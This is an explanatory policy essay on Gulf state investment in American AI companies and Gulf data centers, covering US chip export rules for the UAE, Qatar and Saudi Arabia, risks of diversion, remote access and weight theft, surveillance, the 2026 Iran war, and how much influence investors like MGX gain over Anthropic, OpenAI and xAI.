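# The debate over Gulf money and compute in frontier AI development

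## The investors, the data centers and the US export rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. It takes large amounts of money and compute, the processing power of advanced chips in data centers. Three Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, are trying to supply both. Their state-backed investors are buying stakes in leading American AI companies, and their governments are building large data centers at home that use American chips. Those chips are subject to US export controls, so the US government decides how many reach the Gulf, who gets them and on what terms.

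Critics in Congress, think tanks and the AI safety field argue that relying on Gulf money and compute could help China, give autocracies leverage and let foreign governments influence AI companies. They add that Emirati payments to the Trump family's crypto firm taint the policy. Supporters reply that the Gulf has capital and energy that American companies need, and that China would gladly become the Gulf's partner if the United States refused. Much of this argument depends on what the United States has permitted, which is less than the headlines suggest in some respects and more in others.

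### The institutions

G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and Core42 is its cloud subsidiary. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm that invests in AI, holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both G42 and MGX. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, so American officials who discuss chip security with the country's security establishment are dealing with the chairman of G42, which wants the chips.

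Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. The state oil company, Aramco, has since bought a stake in a deal that closed around the start of November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). After Humain's launch, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up a national AI company, QAI, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield in December 2025, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a survey of the public record by the software company iFynx.

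Gulf governments want an industry that can outlast oil, and data centers let them turn cheap energy into something they can sell abroad. AI companies need tens of billions of dollars and huge amounts of electricity, and a state that controls its funds and its power grid can provide both quickly.

### From the 2023 license requirement to the Gulf tour

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to dozens of other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Sellers then needed an export license to ship the chips to these countries. A license is government permission for a particular export and can carry security conditions. The law firm Hogan Lovells' note *US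 intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* gives two grounds for the extension: national security and the risk of diversion, which is the physical transfer of chips from an approved buyer or place to one that is not approved.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and to accept security terms that the two companies had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Later deals also provided American technology on the condition that the recipients limit their ties to China.

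In its last days, the Biden administration tried to set general rules for such arrangements. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes different restrictions for each tier and special programs for trusted buyers. The Gulf states were in the middle tier, where each country could import up to roughly 50,000 high-end chips through 2027 outside those programs. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

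President Trump landed in Riyadh the same day. During his tour, Humain announced large purchases from the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD. The United States and the UAE also agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports at the time, citing people familiar with a preliminary agreement, said the UAE would be allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Permission came only on November 19, 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

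### The UAE rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced much of this case-by-case licensing for the UAE with a standing rule. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for the American campaign against Iran. It also said the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic data center spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) also points to the revenue that American technology companies stood to gain.

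The Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, widens access to license exceptions but leaves the licensing requirements in place, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' analysis, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). Much of the press oversimplified the result by describing it as license-free trade.

US export regulations sort countries into groups, which determine the license exceptions an exporter may use. An exception lets exporters ship without applying for a license. Until July the UAE was in Country Group D:3, for chemical and biological concerns, and D:4, for missile technology. These listings ruled out several exceptions. For instance, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-capable drone at an Emirati trade fair. BIS then moved the UAE from both groups to A:5, whose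 members get the most favorable treatment. However, the UAE did not get the full use that A:5 members normally have of the group's main exception, which covers many military, satellite and industrial items. In the UAE, it applies only to recipients on an approved list.

For chips the move created a problem. BIS had been enforcing its chip license requirement against countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Leaving D:4 for A:5 would thus have freed every buyer in the UAE at a stroke. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement in force for the UAE specifically. A buyer there still needs a license by default, and the exemption belongs only to the following:

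- agencies of the UAE government, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Both the final recipient and every end user must be on the list. Anthropic is not on it, but any company may ask to be added. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally take part in license reviews, have no stated role. The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer may import. BIS expects the rule as a whole to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single license can cover tens of thousands of chips.

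The authorization for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The introduction to the rule explains that they will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define that phrase. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, takes it to mean having a US headquarters, but G42 could conceivably have one without much American ownership.

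G42's publicly known plans concern ownership. In mid-July the company was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), Al Bayan's Arabic summary of a Wall Street Journal report. By early September it had begun tentative talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars, the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026). Neither report describes a completed sale. It is far from clear that selling a minority stake would satisfy BIS, since Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman and Abu Dhabi could keep control.

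MGX received something weaker, a sentence in the introduction in which BIS states that it intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX still has to apply, and the law firm Steptoe notes that it is not an approved entity. The sentence nonetheless drew the sharpest political reaction. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, in part because MGX had used the Trump family firm's digital currency in a $2 billion investment.

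Approval does not override the controls in part 744 of the regulations, which restrict exports according to who will use an item and for what. An approved buyer in Abu Dhabi cannot receive chips for a prohibited use without a license. The separate rule on Chinese ownership also still applies. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for these chips even if it is located in the UAE, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

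### Qatar and Saudi Arabia

Washington took a different approach with Qatar. On November 23, 2026, it announced a "Super Intelligence" partnership, using the administration's term for AI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI and up to 200,000 for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical and remote access to the chips and for checking customers' identities, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

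As published, Qatar's terms are stricter than the UAE's. Qatar has a limit, an end date and a fixed division between its own company and American ones, while the UAE has a list of buyers with no published limit for them. It is hard to judge how strict the terms are, because the detailed security conditions are not public and the UAE's 2025 framework may contain obligations that the July rule does not repeat.

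Saudi Arabia appears to have no recent agreement on this scale, and its recent news has been about commercial deals. In October 2026, Humain expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

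Four days before the Qatar announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters must already obey this interim final rule, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change it. The rule mainly addresses remote access, the use of chips over a network from another country. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in a foreign data center, and controls on shipping do little to prevent that. It is disputed how far earlier rules already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's position on past arrangements as contestable.

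Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's older H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's compute among them. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

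This control matters in the Gulf because it is in part 744, which UAE approvals do not override. G42 can import chips without a license today, but it would need one to turn a large cluster over to a Chinese customer, even long after delivery. Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license if they want to continue.

The rule also adds license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, none of them in the Gulf, and restores the older requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which still include Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exports of model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run an AI model. That control was never enforced. BIS has thus tightened the rules on who may use chips in the Gulf but removed a restriction on the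 models that might be stored there.

### Chips announced, authorized and delivered

Chip counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much power the chips need. If a 100-megawatt site holds 35,000 chips, each chip accounts for about 2.9 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Other chip counts and site capacities scale in proportion.

| Quantity | Status | Chips | Power |
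|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Authorized | 35,000 each | 0.1 GW each |
| QAI | Agreed ceiling through 2028 | 100,000 | 0.29 GW |
| US-operated sites in Qatar | Agreed ceiling through 2028 | 200,000 | 0.57 GW |
| UAE, per year | Reported in the press | 500,000 | 1.43 GW |

Qatar's total is therefore about 0.9 gigawatts, spread over two years. The reported UAE ceiling would allow another 1.4 gigawatts every year, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor produces. At that rate, the planned 5-gigawatt campus would be full in about three and a half years. Assuming the same power per chip, Humain's 84 megawatts would run about 29,000 chips. These are rough estimates, since newer chips tend to draw more power.

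Announced chip totals are goals, and export authorizations only permit shipments, so neither shows how many chips have been installed. The July rule has made it harder to count the chips authorized for the UAE. The regulation does not mention the reported figure of 500,000 a year, but under its text G42 no longer has to stay within its limit of 35,000, at least until April 2027.

There is less evidence of delivery. AMD chips are running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers, according to the companies' announcement in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). BIS published no count of chips installed in the UAE with the July rule. QAI was deploying advanced chips with the Qatari firm MEEZA by early October, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). That was seven weeks before Washington announced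 the larger deal, under which iFynx found no confirmed sale as of December 7. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) likewise reports an approval for Qatar, and a plan by Nvidia's partners to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030.

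## Should frontier compute be located in the Gulf?

Only a small part of the compute planned for the Gulf exists yet. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of a July 2026 rule, reports that G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of undisclosed size, before that month. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the planned campuses would make possible.

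### How Gulf compute could help China

China could obtain chips, computing time or finished models from the Gulf, and a safeguard that protects one of these may not protect the others.

Diversion gives Chinese entities the chips themselves. A buyer might ship servers onward or report a delivery that never happened. Inspectors can check for this fairly easily because Nvidia's newest chips mostly come in racks that weigh more than a ton. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities against smuggling networks, according to the Federal Register text of the July rule.

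A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents remotely and keep the result. Inspectors can't detect this by counting racks, because no hardware is missing. Only the operator's records would reveal the customer, so the safeguards are identity checks, usage logs and outside audits.

A hacker or an employee can copy the weights of an American model running at the site without obtaining the chips or renting compute. The defenses are cybersecurity, staff vetting and careful choice of which models to keep there. The suspects include Russia as well as China. The Cipher Brief expects Russian intelligence services to take an interest in the Abu Dhabi campus because a breach would embarrass the United States.

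A single export license can address all of these risks. The license that the US granted in 2024 for a Microsoft site in the UAE required the company to bar certain people from the building, Axios reported in *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). According to Verdict, they included people from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

### G42's record and the warnings about it

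Much of the suspicion comes from G42's past. The Biden administration had flagged the company as a security risk over its links to Chinese companies and government agencies. In December 2023 G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) described this decision as picking America's side.

Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee doubt that G42's break with China was complete. They say Sheikh Tahnoon built close business relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both of which they associate with the Chinese military. They also cite press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, and that US intelligence officials caught G42 supplying American technology that improved Chinese missiles. The missile allegation is the most serious in the record because it concerns G42's actions,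 not only its associations. However, the intelligence behind it is secret, and the staff relied on journalists' accounts.

Members of both parties have raised security concerns. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. In July 2024 two other House Republicans, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before Microsoft's partnership with the company went further. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, demanded that Lutnick testify about the July rule, including its security risks. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, predicted that the UAE would become a back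 door for China.

There is no publicly documented case of chips leaving a Gulf data center for China. The closest is a January 2025 Reuters report in which an unnamed source said smugglers had moved AI chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, but that describes trade through a commercial hub rather than chips taken from data centers. This record is mildly reassuring at best, because Gulf data centers have held few advanced chips so far and illicitly renting out chips would leave much less trace than removing them.

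David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, called the worries about China "bogus" in March 2026. He argued that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centers if they served China, according to The National (2026). This argument is weak because Iran had reason to hit American property in a neighboring state regardless of who else rented space there, and a data center can serve both American and Chinese customers.

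### What the July rule removed and the November rule restored

The limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers were conditions in export licenses. A Just Security analysis argues that those limits disappeared once G42 no longer needed licenses. It adds that American officials now have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which makes it harder to protect model weights.

Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs stress that the rule benefits only buyers approved by name. That does little to answer the complaint, because those buyers include G42 and Core42, the companies the critics trust least.

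Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). At an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, he emphasized verification through export controls, cybersecurity and physical security. The State Department gave this some support in spring 2026, when it acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", the company's secured system for American chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In the same statement, the department tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance".

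None of this is a published audit. In October 2025, G42 was promoting its security as built to "meet and exceed license conditions", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Nine months later, it no longer needed a license for new chips, so outsiders had no current license conditions to measure its security against.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since addressed part of the complaint. Morrison Foerster explains that it binds whoever holds the chips later, even if they took no part in the original sale. G42 may still rent Chinese companies up to about 760 H100s' worth of compute without a license, but that is tiny by frontier standards. xAI trained its Grok 4 model in 2025 with a cluster of 200,000 chips, according to Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think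 tank.

A Chinese customer that hides behind a company registered elsewhere is a bigger problem. The November rule applies when an exporter, or whoever later transfers the chips, has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. A license could instead require G42 to report on its customers regularly, whether or not anyone suspected them. So the Just Security analysts' point about remote access, made before November, now holds only in part, but their point about visibility still stands.

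### Could a host government use the data centers as leverage?

Some AI safety writers would object to building frontier data centers in autocracies even if China gained nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected AI to surpass human abilities within a few years, and thought the computing clusters companies were then planning might train and run such systems. On that view, the clusters belong in the United States or closely allied democracies. A Gulf ruler who hosted them might let the model weights leak, seize the site at a decisive moment, or extract concessions because everyone knew seizure was possible.

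Later writers have narrowed the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes putting training clusters in the Gulf, warned that undemocratic governments could expropriate large data centers on their soil. But he worried less about these governments than about China, reasoning that a government that can run frontier models cannot necessarily develop new ones. Egan's CNAS report makes a similar distinction on national security grounds. It would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying partners elsewhere with "subfrontier" compute.

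A host's leverage depends first on who runs the site. OpenAI announced in 2025 that G42 would build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt section of the Abu Dhabi campus, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. An American operator chooses the staff, holds the encryption keys and can delete the model weights remotely, which makes it harder to steal them unnoticed. But the Emirati government still controls the land, the electricity and the police, and it could shut the site down or occupy it. American ownership would add a legal claim to compensation but would not prevent a shutdown or occupation. If G42 both owned and operated a site, the government would hardly need to seize it, because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

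Seizure would also harm the host. The seized chips would keep working, but Washington could stop deliveries of new chips, spare parts and software, and the hardware would fall behind within a few years. The host would also risk losing its American investments and military protection. In an ordinary industry, these losses would exceed the gains from seizure. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also depends on the premise that a few months of control over the most capable systems could outweigh all of them. Someone who rejects that premise can treat seizure as a commercial risk of the kind oil companies have long managed.

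The risks also depend on whether developers use the site to train models or to serve them. If a developer trains its best model in Abu Dhabi, the host has access to the building that holds the model before its release, and an interruption could set the developer back by months. A developer that only serves finished models there can move the traffic elsewhere if it has spare capacity. The weights could still be stolen, however, because the full set must be on site to run the model.

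The distinction between training models and serving them has also become harder to enforce. According to Egan, developers now use much of their compute after the initial training, for reinforcement learning and for generating new training data with models. Chips used to serve customers can do some of this work. A promise to use a Gulf site only for serving models would therefore mean little unless someone monitored what ran there.

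Gulf companies currently seem some way from training frontier models themselves. In 2025, G42 was authorized to receive 35,000 chips, about a sixth of the number in Grok 4's cluster, although G42's chips are newer and considerably more powerful. Most of the recent Gulf deals apply existing models to banking or industry, according to Just Security, and Saudi officials were already emphasizing applications over training before the war with Iran. The July rule would let G42 grow well beyond its 2025 authorization if it chose to.

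### Surveillance

Repression requires less compute than frontier training, so export limits are poorly suited to preventing it. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two systems already in use in the United Arab Emirates, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai. Each draws on thousands of cameras and uses software to recognize faces and interpret behavior. Police use them for everything from traffic offenses to national security, in a country that severely punishes political dissent. The Senate Banking Committee staff also point to an app that the Emirati government used to track users' movements and conversations.

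These examples show that the government is willing to watch people closely and has done so without frontier data centers. More compute could extend this surveillance, for example by letting language models read and summarize far more private messages than human analysts could. That worry applies most directly to the security agencies' own computers, because the July rule exempts government bodies from the chip license requirement and the agencies would not need an American cloud company.

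The rule may also have opened a route for exporting intrusion software and network surveillance tools to the UAE's government. Squire Patton Boggs notes that an exception for cybersecurity products, which covers these tools, had excluded government users in the UAE because of the country groups the country was in. The UAE has now left those groups, so its government bodies qualify for the exception as the regulations are written. BIS did not draw attention to this change.

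Even when American companies supply the technology, the host government can decide the rules for its use, according to CSIS. Its example is Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI through which residents renew licenses and access health services.

### Energy and the Chinese alternative

The case for building in the Gulf starts with a shortage of electricity in the United States. Data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028, according to CSIS. New sites often wait for permits and grid connections. Gulf states have cheap energy, lighter regulation and governments that can push a project through. They have also proposed "digital embassies", which would let a foreign government or company store data on servers in the Gulf under its home country's law.

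In comments quoted by Il Foglio, McGuire argued that sending chips to Abu Dhabi would worsen an already severe shortage and slow American AI development. The two sides disagree about whether American companies are short of chips or of power. If these companies have chips they cannot power, a Gulf site would put idle hardware to use, but if they have power and are waiting for chips, it would take hardware that American sites could use. BIS asserts in its July rule that exports to the UAE will not compromise construction in the United States, but it published no estimate to support this.

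Supporters also argue that a refusal would benefit China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the hope that access to American chips could draw the UAE and other "swing states" away from Chinese technology. Egan warns of a repeat of telecommunications, where Huawei supplies about 30% of the world's equipment. Many countries accepted inferior Chinese systems because the alternatives cost more or took longer to arrange. Data centers are expensive to replace, so an early choice of supplier can last for decades.

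The critics reply that China does not have enough chips to sell. Egan agrees that limited access to advanced chips currently constrains China's AI exports. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. The UAE's reported allowance alone was 500,000 better chips a year. Chinese production has had time to grow since then, and Beijing has put close to $100 billion into its main chip fund. The Gulf could also download Chinese models for free and run them on whatever chips it has. China is a plausible supplier for everyday government and business uses, but in 2025 it could not have supplied enough chips to fill a 5-gigawatt campus.

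This weakens the case for meeting every Gulf demand more than the case for selling chips there at all. Washington could attach conditions to sales, as it did under Biden, and G42's decision to drop Chinese suppliers suggests that a buyer with few alternatives will accept them. The Just Security analysis criticizes the July rule for giving up this leverage without any visible new commitments from the UAE on security or on its relations with China and Russia. Washington still has some leverage because BIS can quickly revise its list of approved buyers.

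Egan recommends something close to conditional access. The United States should continue to build secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards that also prevent either country from overtaking it in compute. Egan would have Australia and the United Kingdom host frontier work that America cannot accommodate. Egan concedes that smugglers have already supplied China with controlled chips, and that undemocratic states with money and spare energy could surpass American compute if safeguards fail. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly warns that without effective governance and lasting leverage, the Gulf projects could become American-led "in name only".

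### The 2026 war

The war with Iran made the physical safety of the sites a practical concern. Before it began, Yacoubian and Zabin warned in CSIS's analysis that Iran and its allies might attack data centers as they had attacked oil facilities. A drone strike in 2019 disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production. In 2024, damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

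Iran struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, according to Just Security. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in the summer, when a ceasefire collapsed and missiles hit the company's Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. American ownership, which offers some protection against the host government, may have made the sites more attractive targets for Iran.

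The war also undercut the Gulf's claim to speed. Two of the Just Security analysts had built a model of data center economics, in which connecting a 100-megawatt site took an average of 22 months in the UAE before the war and 24 in the United States. They then added three wartime costs:

- a six-month delay in construction;
- a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, because of disrupted shipping;
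- war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year.

With these changes, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. The delay alone turns a two-month lead into a four-month lag. The insurance would cost $20 million a year on a site that cost $4 billion to build. The construction surcharge matters less, since chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of an AI data center.

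The result depends heavily on how long the fighting lasts. If the delays ended, the UAE would regain its small lead in construction time, though insurers might keep charging for the risk. Satellite images showed work on Stargate UAE continuing despite the attacks. The comparison also concerns 100-megawatt sites, while the strongest argument for the Gulf is that it can supply gigawatts in one place. American grid connections at that scale may take much longer than two years.

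War could also create a slower staffing problem, because foreign engineers can leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

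## Does Gulf investment give influence over AI companies?

Gulf states also own shares in the American companies that would use their data centers. They could influence these companies in three ways. The first is formal control through votes, board seats and vetoes. The second is informal pressure, mainly because a company that expects to need an investor's money in the next funding round has a reason not to offend that investor. The third is dependence, because a government can interrupt the work of a company that relies on data centers in its country.

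A company can be exposed to one of these without the others. Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its preliminary filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). But about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, so it still had strong reason to consider those companies' interests.

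### What Gulf investors have bought

| Company | Investor | Known purchases | Sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund | Shares sold by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, March 2024 | About $500 million |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | MGX | Rounds of February 2026 (as a co-leader) and May 2026; public offering of November 2026 | Undisclosed |
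| OpenAI | MGX | Several rounds since October 2024, including one of $122 billion that it co-led | Undisclosed |
| xAI | MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | $20 billion round, January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Humain | The same round | $3 billion |

Anthropic (2026) confirmed that MGX took part in its $65 billion round of May 2026. The announcement lists MGX among the "significant investors", after four lead investors and six co-leaders, but does not disclose how much MGX invested or whether it received any rights. Qatar's fund is not on the list but also took part, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The fund had also invested in the $30 billion round in February, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Anthropic raises $30 Billion funding at $380 billion valuation*.

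The size of MGX's stake in Anthropic is hard to estimate. Shortly before the February round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) described talks about an investment of "hundreds of millions of dollars". In November MGX put its unrealized gain at about $20 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). A few hundred million dollars invested in February could not have grown that much, so MGX must have invested far more or bought shares earlier at a lower price. The Dubai developer Hussain Sajwani paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At that rate of return, about $340 million of shares bought in 2024 would account for MGX's entire gain.

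### Formal control

Anthropic's rules leave an outside shareholder little formal power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes. The shares MGX bought in the public offering carry one vote each, and MGX could not outvote the founders on those matters even if every other shareholder joined it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would weaken it as a check on the founders but give Abu Dhabi no more power.

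Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of the for-profit company, and it can remove them. Leading a funding round therefore does not give MGX control of the board. MGX may still have negotiated contractual rights, such as access to financial information, which a private company need not publish. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against its mission a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. But the power to appoint directors protects better against a foreign shareholder, because a duty to balance interests does not determine who sits on the board.

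xAI has no comparable body. Elon Musk merged it into the rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to EnterpriseAM. Musk held most of SpaceX's votes before it went public in June. At the merger's prices, Humain's $3 billion bought roughly a quarter of one percent of the combined company, far too little to win a vote. But an investor who persuades Musk may need to persuade nobody else, whereas at Anthropic or OpenAI a board that Musk's counterparts do not appoint could object.

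American law on foreign investment also concentrates on formal rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review deals that give a foreign investor control of an American business. If the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that come with any of the following:

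- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings;
- access to technical information that is not public;
- a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

The president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. A truly passive stake, however large, generally escapes review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which gives Gulf funds a reason to forgo formal rights. CFIUS also has little power over informal pressure from the prospect of future investment, because that prospect is not a formal right. It does not review an American company's decision to build a data center in Abu Dhabi unless the decision involves foreign investment in an American business.

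### Amodei's memo and the next funding round

In July 2025, Wired reported on an internal message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Falling behind would be more than a commercial problem for Anthropic, because the company justifies building frontier AI partly on the ground that developers concerned with safety should be among the leaders.

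Amodei wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf but still opposed building large training clusters there. He argued that a cluster would give an authoritarian government physical power over a technology that could bring military dominance, while a shareholder without control would receive only a financial return.

Amodei acknowledged in the memo that the investment would "enrich dictators", but called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. Amodei also conceded that the prospect of later investments would give Gulf states some soft power, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other demands. Anthropic planned to see how much it could raise without such concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

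Critics saw a contradiction between the memo and Anthropic's public stance. The Decoder contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The National noted that Anthropic had defended strict chip export rules in 2025. In 2024, the company had reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei expected the charge of hypocrisy and argued in the memo that a company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and, if that rule fails, reluctantly do what its competitors are doing.

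This reply is logically sound, but it would equally justify building a training cluster in Abu Dhabi once competitors had built theirs. Only the distinction between accepting Gulf money and building clusters there rules that out. Amodei's concession about soft power weakens the distinction, because an investor could make further investment conditional on building a cluster.

Anthropic can now raise very large sums without a Gulf state's approval. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering brought in about $91.6 billion before expenses. Seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf, provided another $26 billion. By comparison, MGX's whole first fund raised $49 billion to invest in many companies. These figures do not show that the memo was unreasonable, because Amodei could not have counted on such an offering in July 2025.

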